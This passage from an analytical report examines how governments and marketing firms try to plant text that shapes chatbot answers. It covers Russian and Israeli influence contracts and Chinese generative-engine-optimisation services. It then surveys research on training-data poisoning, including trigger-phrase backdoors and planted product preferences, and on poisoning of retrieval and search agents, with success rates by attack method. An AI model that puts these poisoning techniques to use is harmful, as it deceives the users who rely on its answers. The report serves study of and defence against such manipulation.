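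None of this casts doubt on the SDA's interest in chatbots. The Armenian sites show that it, or somebody working to the same plan, took real steps, even if it may have added AI to its proposals because the subject was fashionable in the Kremlin. The figure of 200,000 pages is also plausible, as anyone can download Wikipedia. The suggestion that copying Wikipedia is enough to compete with it is much less plausible. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that such copies rarely last because they lack the editors to keep them up to date. The SDA's best chance would be with narrow questions in languages other than English. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, pointed out that developers may not have enough staff who know smaller languages to keep manipulative sources out of training data.

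### Israel's contract for "GPT framing"

A filing in Washington is more explicit than anything in the SDA leak. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered under FARA on 18 September 2025. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that its contract with the advertising group Havas, acting for the State of Israel, was worth $6 million through the end of the year.

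According to Responsible Statecraft, Clock Tower agreed to supply "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT, short for generative pre-trained transformer, is the type of model behind ChatGPT. In other words, the firm promised to publish material that would lead chatbots to describe certain subjects in Israel's preferred terms.

The phrase doesn't specify a route. Responsible Statecraft discussed it in terms of training data, as did Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels*. But the first contract ran for only three and a half months. A page that Clock Tower published in October could hardly have gone through a crawl and a training run and affected answers by December. The contract's monthly search engine optimisation campaigns fit retrieval better. (The half-billion shekels in Ynet's headline, roughly 150 million dollars, refers to a wider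 publicity campaign, of which the chatbot work is a small part.)

The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* identified at least 11 sites that Clock Tower had set up. They include Econora (on economic cooperation), Justorium (on law), Fact Signal (presented as a fact-checking site) and Truth About Iran. Each looks like an independent organisation at first glance but includes a statement that Clock Tower runs it "on behalf of the State of Israel". During the war with Iran, the network published hundreds of pages of articles within weeks.

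Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was using the sites to influence search results and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. He denied that this was a foreign influence campaign, pointed to his public filings and said he was correcting false claims by Iran. In *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, Poulson counted roughly 100 foreign-agent filings by the firm. The latest contract the Washington Examiner saw provided $6 million plus a $3 million advertising budget.

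There is little evidence that the sites worked. The newspaper could not get ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Claude to cite any of them. A site can affect an answer without being cited, and a journalist's informal test could easily miss an effect on particular questions. Still, the sites seem hard to find for a contract that costs Israel more than a million dollars a month. As with the SDA, the clearest numerical target has little to do with chatbots. The contract requires 50 million impressions a month from paid media.

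### John Mark Dougan and other governments

Researchers connect John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow, with the CopyCop websites. As Sadeghi and Blachez reported in their article on the Pravda network, he told a round table in Moscow in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. This is an unusually open statement of the aim, but Dougan has no known role in the Pravda network, so his remark can't establish why TigerWeb built it. He was also promoting an idea to a sympathetic audience, and his remark is not evidence that the method had worked.

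Other Russian propagandists are interested in AI. RUSI's *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*, a study of Russian-linked online channels, found a diverse range of actors discussing it. But their interest does not show that they plan to plant text in chatbots' sources.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable plan or contract for China or Iran. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, said at a March 2026 event that authoritarian governments were optimising their propaganda for AI (recorded in FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools*, 2026). That is an American critic's description, not a statement by any of those governments. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) examines how China and Russia use AI to manipulate information abroad, but it relies on desk research and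 expert discussions rather than internal documents. The operators of Glassbridge, the Chinese network that DFRLab looked for in training archives, do not seem to have designed it for crawlers, since Common Crawl saved many of its pages as empty shells.

### The trade in AI visibility

Operators who want to influence a chatbot can buy the service from ordinary marketing firms. Companies now pay for generative engine optimisation to have AI answers mention their products, and some suppliers do this with invented material.

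The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV exposed part of this trade at its annual consumer-rights gala on 15 March 2026. At CCTV's request, an industry insider used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program openly on sale on a Chinese shopping platform, to promote a nonexistent smart wristband called the Apollo-9 (China Media Project, 2026). According to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026), he generated more than ten articles that gave the device impossible specifications, and two AI models ranked it highly within days. TechRepublic's *China Probe* reports that this took only hours, and describes the planted texts as expert reviews, industry rankings and user feedback.

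Commercial suppliers work on a larger scale. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state channel, reported that some publish large volumes of promotional articles on major platforms to influence what AI systems recommend. They claim they can put a client's product near the top of AI answers for a fee. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) quotes the general manager of one such company as saying it was among the first to offer the service. CCTV also accused some providers of mass-producing false information (Lv, *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*). Chinese regulators and experts responded with warnings about "data poisoning" (Cheng, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, 2026).

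The speed of the change suggests retrieval poisoning instead. CCTV also chose an easy case, because an invented product has little or no other information about it online. Controlled experiments on GEO are better evidence of what the technique can do for an existing brand than a television demonstration with two chatbots.

The gala was about consumer fraud, but some accounts of the Chinese trade also mention foreign interference. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to "cross-border exploitation". An AI system wrote that summary, so it is poor evidence that a foreign government has bought such services. A foreign government could easily buy them, though, because the software was on open sale and a supplier may not know or care who the client is.

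### Where marketing ends

A hotel that publishes clear, accurate pages so that a chatbot will mention it is doing ordinary marketing. The seller of an imaginary wristband is deceiving customers, but for commercial gain, which is better handled by false advertising law than by a theory of propaganda. GEO becomes covert influence when somebody uses it for a political purpose and either hides who is responsible or makes one client's message look like the agreement of several independent sources. An operation can mislead people even by carefully selecting true statements.

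The SDA's projects are covert. Its plan for the think tank lists "technical work on concealment" as a task, and the Armenian proposal specifies Turkish servers, also for concealment.

Clock Tower X is harder to classify because its client is on public record and its sites carry the required notices. But Craig Holman of Public Citizen, an American group that campaigns on government ethics, called Israel's current lobbying "anything but normal". Parscale argues that getting accurate information into AI systems is ethical. Even if everything on the sites were accurate, presenting one government's message under 11 names and identities would make it seem more widely supported than it is.

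A visitor to Fact Signal can read the disclosure notice and discount the article accordingly, but a chatbot may summarise the article without the notice, leading its user to mistake government publicity for the work of an independent fact-checker. Clock Tower can therefore comply fully with FARA and still reach people who don't know that Israel paid for what they are reading. Whether they find out depends largely on the chatbot's developer, who could have the assistant mention such a notice whenever it uses the page.

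## Can planted text change what a model learns in training?

Whatever the Social Design Agency meant by "training" six AI platforms, planted text can change a chatbot's answers through training only if it gets into the training corpus and the model learns it well enough to affect the finished chatbot. Researchers have tested both steps, mainly with simulated attacks on small models. Their results are worrying for backdoors but much less clear for the ordinary claims and opinions that propagandists mostly want to spread.

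### Getting into the corpus

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how much text planted in comment sections would get through the software that developers use to prepare training data. Victoria Graf and her colleagues took 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of December 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. They simulated an attack by replacing real comments in the saved pages with planted questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words, and posted nothing on live websites. They then ran the altered pages through the software.

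The software first extracts plain text from a page's code and discards menus and other clutter. After this step, 71.9% of the planted comments remained. Rule-based filters then drop pages that are, for example, too short or too repetitive. A language filter keeps only English pages, and a quality filter removes pages that score poorly. Of the pages that still held a planted comment after extraction, 5.5% passed all these filters. The approximate numbers for every million pages in the crawl are as follows.

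| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Multiplying 3.4% by 71.9% and 5.5% gives about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 planted comments in the final corpus, a number that comes from research on backdoors, would therefore need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 divided by 0.0013). Most of these would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,500. Graf and colleagues consider even the larger number within reach of automated commenting software.

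The real number is probably higher than the estimated 3.4%, although Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how many pages are open to attack. They confirmed that they could post automatically on their own installation of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with anonymous comments allowed. Many real sites require a login, hold comments for approval or block spam, and the estimate includes pages with such protections. The language filter, however, lowers the estimate. It removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, presumably because most were not in English, and a developer who wanted text in other languages would keep many of them. The filters also came from a single public corpus, Dolma 3, and commercial developers may use stricter or more lenient ones.

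Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067%). The comparison overstates the threat, because to reach 0.13% an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has comments, and would add only a few dozen words to each.

Advertising did not work as a way to plant text, because ads load through scripts and their text is missing from Common Crawl, like that of many Glassbridge articles. The researchers also tested a newer practice, in which developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the claims that favoured one company over another, so it may protect less against persuasion than against sabotage.

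### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, another name for weights. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

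The researchers tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. A hundred planted documents were too few, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already indicates noticeable gibberish.

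Larger models train on more text, so the same 250 documents make up a smaller share of their training data. The documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the attack did not get harder with model size, and they argue that it gets easier in practice because a larger training set offers more places to plant the same number of documents.

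The researchers also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They took an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and resumed its training from the halfway point with poisoned text added. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether either backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

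The experiment by Souly and colleagues does not show that 250 propaganda articles can change a chatbot's account of the war in Ukraine. It tested a backdoor that works only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, and somebody who asks about the war won't type an attacker's secret phrase. A backdoor is probably also easier for a model to learn than a false belief. A made-up trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other document contradicts the poisoned ones, whereas a false story about Ukrainian laboratories has to compete with everything else in the corpus on that subject. The closest parallel in propaganda is an invented person or event, which the researchers did not test.

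Even for backdoors, the estimate of 190,000 attempts combines figures for documents of very different lengths. The poisoned documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50. If the amount of text matters most, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus to match the 420,000 tokens in the experiment's 250 documents, which would take roughly 6.5 million attempts. If the number of times the trigger appears matters most, 250 comments might be enough. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must undergo a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text, which supports the lower number, but they leave this for further research.

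### Beliefs that need no trigger

A year earlier, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had tested something closer to propaganda in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them as chatbots. Three of their four attacks used a trigger. For the fourth, which did not, they wrote dialogues in which an assistant always preferred one product to its rival, or always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. These dialogues and their variations made up 0.1% of the training data.

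After fine-tuning, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, even on questions that had not appeared in training. One answered that California was larger than Texas and gave false areas for both. This matters because developers put a lot of effort into fine-tuning, and one might have expected it to remove the effects of text that outsiders had planted in the web data.

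But 0.1% is a very large dose. It came to 100 million tokens in this experiment and would come to a billion in a corpus of a trillion. Zhang and colleagues argue that poisoning this much text is practical, citing an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, equivalent to 0.27% of their corpus. That may be technically possible, but so much vandalism would be difficult to hide. They also found that a gibberish backdoor could survive fine-tuning at a dose of only 0.001%, but they didn't test planted preferences at such low doses, so that figure can't be applied to beliefs.

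Graf and colleagues tried lower doses of planted text. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 questions with answers favouring one side of each pair. They planted 40 of these in the training data and kept 20 for testing. In the tests, they compared the probability a model gave an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave the same answer when the names were swapped. A model with no preference would favour each company about half the time.

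At a dose of 0.1% planted text, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, which contained no planted text, this 19.0-point shift fell to 2.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a test with 20 questions for each pair of companies.

Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point shift, or about 40%, while the largest kept about 14%. The format of the planted text also mattered. The main experiment used dialogues with labels for the user and the assistant. When the researchers removed the labels, making the text more like an ordinary web page, the largest model showed a similar shift before fine-tuning but none afterwards.

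This is fairly reassuring, since most propaganda consists of articles and posts, not labelled dialogues with a chatbot. But the trend may not continue in larger models. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, though they spread their poison over 100 comparisons, while Graf and colleagues trained each model on only one. The two teams also fine-tuned on different data, and Zhang and colleagues imitated the chat formats of five existing models. Either difference might explain the disagreement. Both experiments used models that are tiny by commercial standards.

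Planted text can probably change a model's preferences more easily than its answers about contested facts. Few people would notice if a chatbot leaned slightly towards Citroën, and a model's training data probably contains no overwhelming case for one brand over another. Changing its answer about who shot down an airliner is probably harder, because the accurate reporting is extensive and fairly consistent. Zhang and colleagues' geographical comparisons are closer to a test of this, but a model with 7 billion parameters and a short training run may not have learned the areas of Texas and California very firmly even without the planted text.

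### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

For backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus. It is unknown whether this also holds for beliefs, and the answer would greatly affect how much text propagandists need to plant.

The smallest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model was 0.001% of about 52 billion tokens, or 520,000 tokens. It shifted the model's preference by 11.2 points before fine-tuning. The following calculation estimates what an attacker would need to match that dose in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, assuming that a planted comment has 50 tokens and that 0.13% of attempts succeed.

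| | If the number matters | If the share matters |
|---|---|---|
| Planted tokens in the corpus | 520,000 | 100 million |
| Planted comments in the corpus | about 10,000 | 2 million |
| Attempts across all crawled pages | about 8 million | about 1.5 billion |

A determined operator could conceivably make 8 million attempts, but 1.5 billion would require trying three-quarters of the pages in a monthly Common Crawl release. These figures cover only the attempts needed to influence a base model, before fine-tuning removes most of the effect.

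Graf and colleagues' results give some support to the view that the amount of planted text matters, because some of their models saw similar amounts at very different shares and shifted to a similar degree. A model with 65 million parameters at a dose of 0.01% and one with 709 million at 0.001% each saw about 270,000 planted tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those doses, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. A third comparison fits less well, because a model with 150 million parameters shifted by 16.0 points and one with 1.3 billion by 11.2, though each saw between 500,000 and 600,000 planted tokens.

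Still, the larger model in each comparison also had a lower share of planted text, so a greater ability to learn from few examples could be making up for the dilution. After fine-tuning, the larger models kept less than half as much of the shift as the smaller ones, and it's impossible to tell whether size or dilution was responsible. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the model and the planted documents the same and vary only the amount of clean text. Souly and colleagues did this for their gibberish backdoor by training two of their smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and the same method would work for preferences.

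A model learns what to write about a subject largely from text on that subject, so the effect of planted text may depend on its share of the documents on that subject in the same language, rather than on the total number of planted documents or their share of the whole corpus. If so, adding a trillion tokens of English computer code would do little to dilute a false claim about Armenian politics. Graf and colleagues warn of a related risk, that an attacker could more easily saturate a language with little text online.

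### Chinese state media in real training data

Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence on training data concerns China's official media rather than covert websites. In the Nature article *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for Chinese state material in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web crawls. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

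They then searched 189.5 million Chinese-language documents for similar wording. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, the software broke each document into sequences of five words and measured how closely they matched those in the state articles. It found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total. This is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was much higher for politics, and reached 24% among documents that mentioned the Communist Party's plenary sessions.

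Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other websites that had copied the text or taken it from a common source. A developer who excluded those government and news sites would therefore leave most of this material in the training data, and a model trained on it could not reliably connect the wording with the state.

Waight and colleagues also tested commercial models for signs that they had learned the material. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases distinctive of state media and checked whether the models could supply the rest. The models did so in 3% to almost 10% of cases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from Chinese web pages. The material was probably in their training data, though this test can't measure its influence on the opinions they express.

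To test the effect of scripted articles, the researchers gave Llama 2 13B, a model with little Chinese in its original training, extra pretraining on Chinese documents. Some versions received state-scripted articles, others received unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics from the same dates, and the rest received random Chinese web text. All versions then went through standard English fine-tuning. When questioned in Chinese, a model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, compared with the original model. All three types of document moved the model in this direction, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted articles answered no and described China as a people's democracy.

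This seems to conflict with Graf and colleagues' experiment, in which planted preferences faded, but the conditions here were much more favourable to the planted text. The articles came at the end of pretraining, with no other text to dilute them, and the model knew little Chinese beforehand. The later fine-tuning was in English, which may have left much of what the model had learned in Chinese untouched. So 6,400 isn't a reliable estimate of how many articles a propagandist would need to influence a new commercial model. But this experiment shows that fine-tuning doesn't always remove a political slant, particularly when the slant is in a different language from the fine-tuning.

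The researchers also compared commercial models' answers in different languages. In one test, nine people rated pairs of answers about Chinese leaders and institutions without knowing each answer's original language. Waight and colleagues report on their website that the raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The team also studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

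These comparisons can't prove that state media caused the difference. Chinese writing produced without state involvement may also be more favourable to China, and developers may fine-tune their models differently in each language. Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each study have other possible explanations, but argue that the influence of state media best explains all the results together. That seems reasonable for China, where they found state media text in a training corpus, showed that models had memorised some of it and produced the effect in an experiment. For the other countries, they have only the correlation.

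They also believe that the influence so far has been unintentional. The Chinese government wrote these articles for Chinese readers, and many of them predate chatbots. So this isn't LLM grooming, but it gives an idea of what it takes to influence training on a national scale. The Chinese state can publish the same text through hundreds of newspapers, have other sites copy it, and censor much of what would contradict it. A covert network can imitate the repetition but can't remove contradicting sources such as the BBC or Wikipedia from the corpus.

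### How the Pravda network compares

DFRLab has found pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, but their effect would depend on what they are about and how many survive a developer's filters. ISD counted 5.8 million articles from the network as of November 2025. If each averaged 500 tokens, the network could contribute at most roughly 2.9 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. This share is within the range of doses that Graf and colleagues tested.

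The estimate is too generous because it assumes that every article gets through and that filters remove no duplicates. It also treats the articles as if they all made the same claim, though they cover everything from the war to provincial sport. A particular false story might appear in a thousand of them, or about 500,000 tokens. That is almost exactly the smallest dose that shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, but it would be only 0.000005% of the corpus, 1/200 of the smallest share in that experiment. A heavily repeated Pravda story could therefore matter if the effect depends on the number of planted tokens, but it would probably have no measurable effect on a large model if the effect depends on their share of the corpus.

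The network could have more influence in languages with little news online, where its translated articles might make up a noticeable share of the text about the war. However, developers who train mainly on English would filter out many of these pages because of their language.

### Distortion without a campaign

The balance of a training corpus can also change because reliable publishers withdraw their text. Graf and colleagues note that many sites keep crawlers out with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid, or with technical limits and legal agreements. News organisations have a commercial reason to do this, since they don't want developers to use their work for free, while propagandists usually want their text copied as widely as possible. Waight and colleagues make the same contrast between traditional producers of high-quality text, who are making it harder to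 access, and governments, which have long distributed their own text for free.

Suppose propaganda makes up 2% of the articles on a subject, and publishers responsible for half of the other articles then block the crawler. The propaganda's share rises to almost 4%, though the propagandist has published nothing new. The effect on a particular model is harder to predict, because its developer may have licensed newspaper articles that are missing from Common Crawl, and other sites may still carry quotations and copies. Blocking probably does the most harm to developers who rely on public archives because they can't afford licences.

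A reference source can spread a contested claim even when nobody is running a campaign. Natural Earth is a free set of map data that volunteers maintain and many mapping programs use. It draws borders according to who controls the territory, so its default map of countries shows Crimea as part of Russia, although the United Nations General Assembly has called on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. Natural Earth also offers a version with the border as Ukraine sees it, but a programmer who downloads the default file may never notice the choice. Software that uses the default file to look up which country a town is in will put the Crimean city of Simferopol in Russia, and a website may then publish the result without naming Natural Earth.

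A crawler could collect the same answer from many websites that appear unrelated. If a model placed Simferopol in Russia, Natural Earth's published rule for drawing borders would be enough to explain the error. An investigator might still suspect a Russian operation, particularly because TigerWeb is based in Simferopol, but attributing the error to an operation would require evidence that the model had learned it from the operation's pages.

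## Can planted text change what a chatbot finds and cites?

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a claim that was never in its training data. To influence the answer, a planted page only has to appear in the search results and be accepted by the model. In experiments, some models accepted such pages easily, while others almost never did. How often planted pages reach the search results is much less clear, because most experiments don't test this.

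### From question to answer

The assistant first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. An operator can't see these queries but can often guess them, especially if the question contains a name or phrase that the operator invented. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who prepares for both the obvious query and the follow-ups that an assistant is likely to try.

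The search service returns a ranked list of results for each query. Each result has an address, a title and a snippet (a short summary under the title), and some services also supply the text of the page. A page that isn't on the list can't affect the answer, and most planted pages on popular subjects probably don't make it. The search company controls the ranking, and an operator can only try to imitate the qualities it rewards.

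The assistant then selects what to read. It may open several pages or rely on the snippets alone, and software may cut a long page into passages and keep those that best match the query. This favours a short page that repeats the wording of the question over a long report that answers it far down the page. A planted page is also free to read, whereas Chen and colleagues could get only a snippet from about 30% of the real search results they collected, because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors.

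The selected text goes into the prompt, and the model writes its answer, sometimes after more searches. How the model treats a planted claim depends partly on the other pages and on what it learned in training. It may leave the claim out, attribute it to a source or state it as fact.

An operator's page can also influence a chatbot's answer without being linked in it. When GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5, the model searched the web in two ways, and only one of them produced citations.

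The chance that a planted page changes an answer is the chance that the search returns it multiplied by the chance that the model then adopts its claim. If a page turns up in 2% of searches on a popular subject, and the model adopts its claim in 30% of those cases, about 0.6% of answers will repeat the claim. If the question is so rare that hardly any other page matches it, the search may return the planted page almost every time. The model is also more likely to adopt the claim, since nothing else in the results contradicts it.

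Google had this problem in 2024 without any attacker, soon after it introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Some of them advised people to eat rocks or put glue on pizza. According to MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results*, the company's head of search, Liz Reid, blamed data voids and said that the bad answers were generally for uncommon queries. Some of the advice came from jokes posted a decade earlier. Little serious writing existed on how many rocks a person should eat, so the summaries had few other sources to draw on.

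### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an operator wants people to believe that the council of a small town, Tolvik, has secretly sold the waterworks to a foreign arms company. The operator publishes the story on a site that looks like a local newspaper, then publishes an "analysis" on the site of a made-up institute, which cites the newspaper. The sale never happened, so no reliable outlet has written about the waterworks.

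A user who has heard the rumour asks an assistant, "Who bought the Tolvik waterworks?" The assistant searches for "Tolvik waterworks sale" and gets ten results. The two planted pages come first, since they are the only ones that mention a sale. The others include the town's home page, a weather forecast and a supplier of pipes. The model learned nothing about the waterworks in training, and the user's question already assumes that a sale took place. A careful assistant would say that it found the claim only on two obscure sites, while a less careful one would name the buyer and cite both pages as sources.

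Suppose a regional newspaper then reports that the council still owns the waterworks and has no plans to sell it. This report can help only if the assistant finds it. If its headline is "Council rejects water rumours", which doesn't mention a sale, it may rank below the planted pages for a query about one. If the assistant opens two of the three relevant pages at random, one of the three possible pairs is the two planted pages, so the newspaper report would have no effect on a third of the answers.

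Even if the assistant reads all three pages, two support the false claim and only one contradicts it. A model that counted pages would repeat the claim. If it detected that the institute relied on the fake newspaper, it could treat the two as a single source. It would then have one unknown site against one established newspaper, and would probably answer that the sale did not happen or that the claim is disputed.

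GDI's test included a real question of this type, about a claim by Russian state-aligned sites that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says this did not happen, and mainstream outlets did not cover it. Researchers asked Mistral Large about the village eight times. Some answers stated the capture as fact, some attributed it to the Russian defence ministry without comment, some added a warning, and some said there was no evidence for it.

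An answer that rejected the claim noted that the Institute for the Study of War, an American group that tracks the front line, did not list Volnoye among recently captured settlements. A reliable source can thus help without mentioning the rumour, if it would normally have reported such an event.

### Planting text in a closed collection

Many early experiments used a fixed collection of documents instead of the web. The best known, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), tested questions from NQ, a dataset of real Google queries. For each target question, the researchers added five texts to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. The system then gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions, even though the attack did not require access to the retrieval software's internal workings. Five earlier attack methods each succeeded on less than 70%.

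Five texts are about 0.0002% of that database, but the model receives only the handful of texts that best match the question, and the planted ones can make up most of these. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains that each planted text has to rank among the top results and then steer the model towards the attacker's desired answer. Planted texts can match a question very closely because the attacker writes them for it, while ordinary documents usually cover a subject more broadly.

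*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adds that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber texts with the correct answer among the top results. Tolvik's single newspaper report would fail by this rule. However, the rule describes one method of attack on one kind of system, and a model that weighs the quality of its sources might behave differently.

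These experiments differ greatly from an attack on a commercial chatbot because the attacker puts text straight into the collection. That is realistic for a wiki that anyone can edit or a company archive with weak controls. On the open web, the attacker must also get past a search engine's spam filters and compete with every other page on the subject. But a closed collection is easier to clean up. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner of a closed collection can inspect and repair it, while the developer of a web-searching assistant doesn't control the pages or, usually, the ranking.

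### Planted pages among real search results

Newer experiments test search agents, models that can search the web, often several times, before they answer. Dong and colleagues inserted one unreliable website, written by a model, into real search results. They tested 17 models on 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks, including misinformation, bias and advertising. The planted site appeared only in the first search, so an agent that searched again had a chance to discount it.

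The attack succeeded most often, in 90.5% of trials, against GPT-4.1-mini in a simple set-up that searched for the user's exact words and passed the results to the model. Hard-to-verify misinformation was the most dangerous of the five risks. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better.

The 90.5% overstates the danger of a typical planted page because Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the planted site had already misled a baseline agent. They also built the cases around events that happened after the models' training had ended, so the models knew little that could contradict the site. This is a sensible way to compare agents on difficult cases, and it resembles breaking news.

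The team also studied searches without an attack and found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results (4.3%) for queries like those of ordinary users came from content farms or similarly poor sites. Turning on web search changed an agent's yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting risky or unproven treatments.

Chen and colleagues found much lower success rates. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each inviting the agent to recommend a product or service. They ran every question once with clean search results and six times with different kinds of planted content, which replaced either the first or the first three of ten results. They counted an attack as successful if the answer recommended the attacker's product. Success rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with an average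 of 13.4%.

| Planted content | Average success, 13 models | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the assistant | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text that poses as evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A snippet that makes a claim missing from the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page from an apparent institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently independent pages | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An apparent institution and two pages that cite it | 37.2% | 65.9% |

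The models were much better at ignoring instructions than at judging evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches a model to recognise suspicious instructions, but a fake institute or an invented consensus contains no instruction to refuse. The model reads what looks like normal research and draws the false conclusion itself.

The number of different sources also mattered. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate was 39% with one apparently independent page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Extra copies of the same institutional page made almost no difference. Placing the planted pages at the top, middle or bottom of the list made no significant difference either, though an assistant that opens only the first few results might be more sensitive to rank.

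If this holds for political claims, the Pravda network's identical articles at different addresses are a poor way to persuade a model that has already found one of them. The copies may still make a search more likely to return at least one. The Social Design Agency's planned combination of encyclopedias, news sites and think tanks would exploit this weakness better, as would Clock Tower X's 11 separately named sites. But Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the number of sources on only one model, and their questions were about products.

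Chen and colleagues build on *GEO* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), which studied an earlier step, how publishers can make their content more visible in AI answers without access to the system that writes them. Most GEO suppliers sell visibility, but a propagandist also needs the answer to present the claim as true. Of the failed attacks that used pages citing one another, 15.0% still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

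### Does more searching help?

Modern agents follow up on what they find, so other evidence often dilutes a single planted page. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that carry out long investigations, discusses a study called Breadcrumbing that supports this. But the attack becomes much more effective if the attacker can add one entry to the results of every search and make these entries support one another. The survey therefore recommends measuring an attacker's strength by the number of planted entries in each round of searching, instead of the total.

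Searching more often doesn't necessarily make a chatbot safer, however. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches per case and recommended the attacker's product in 9.1% of attacks. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches and did so in 0.8%, apparently because it relied more on what it had learned in training. Relying on training helps when the user asks about well-known products but would help less with an event from last week. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others.

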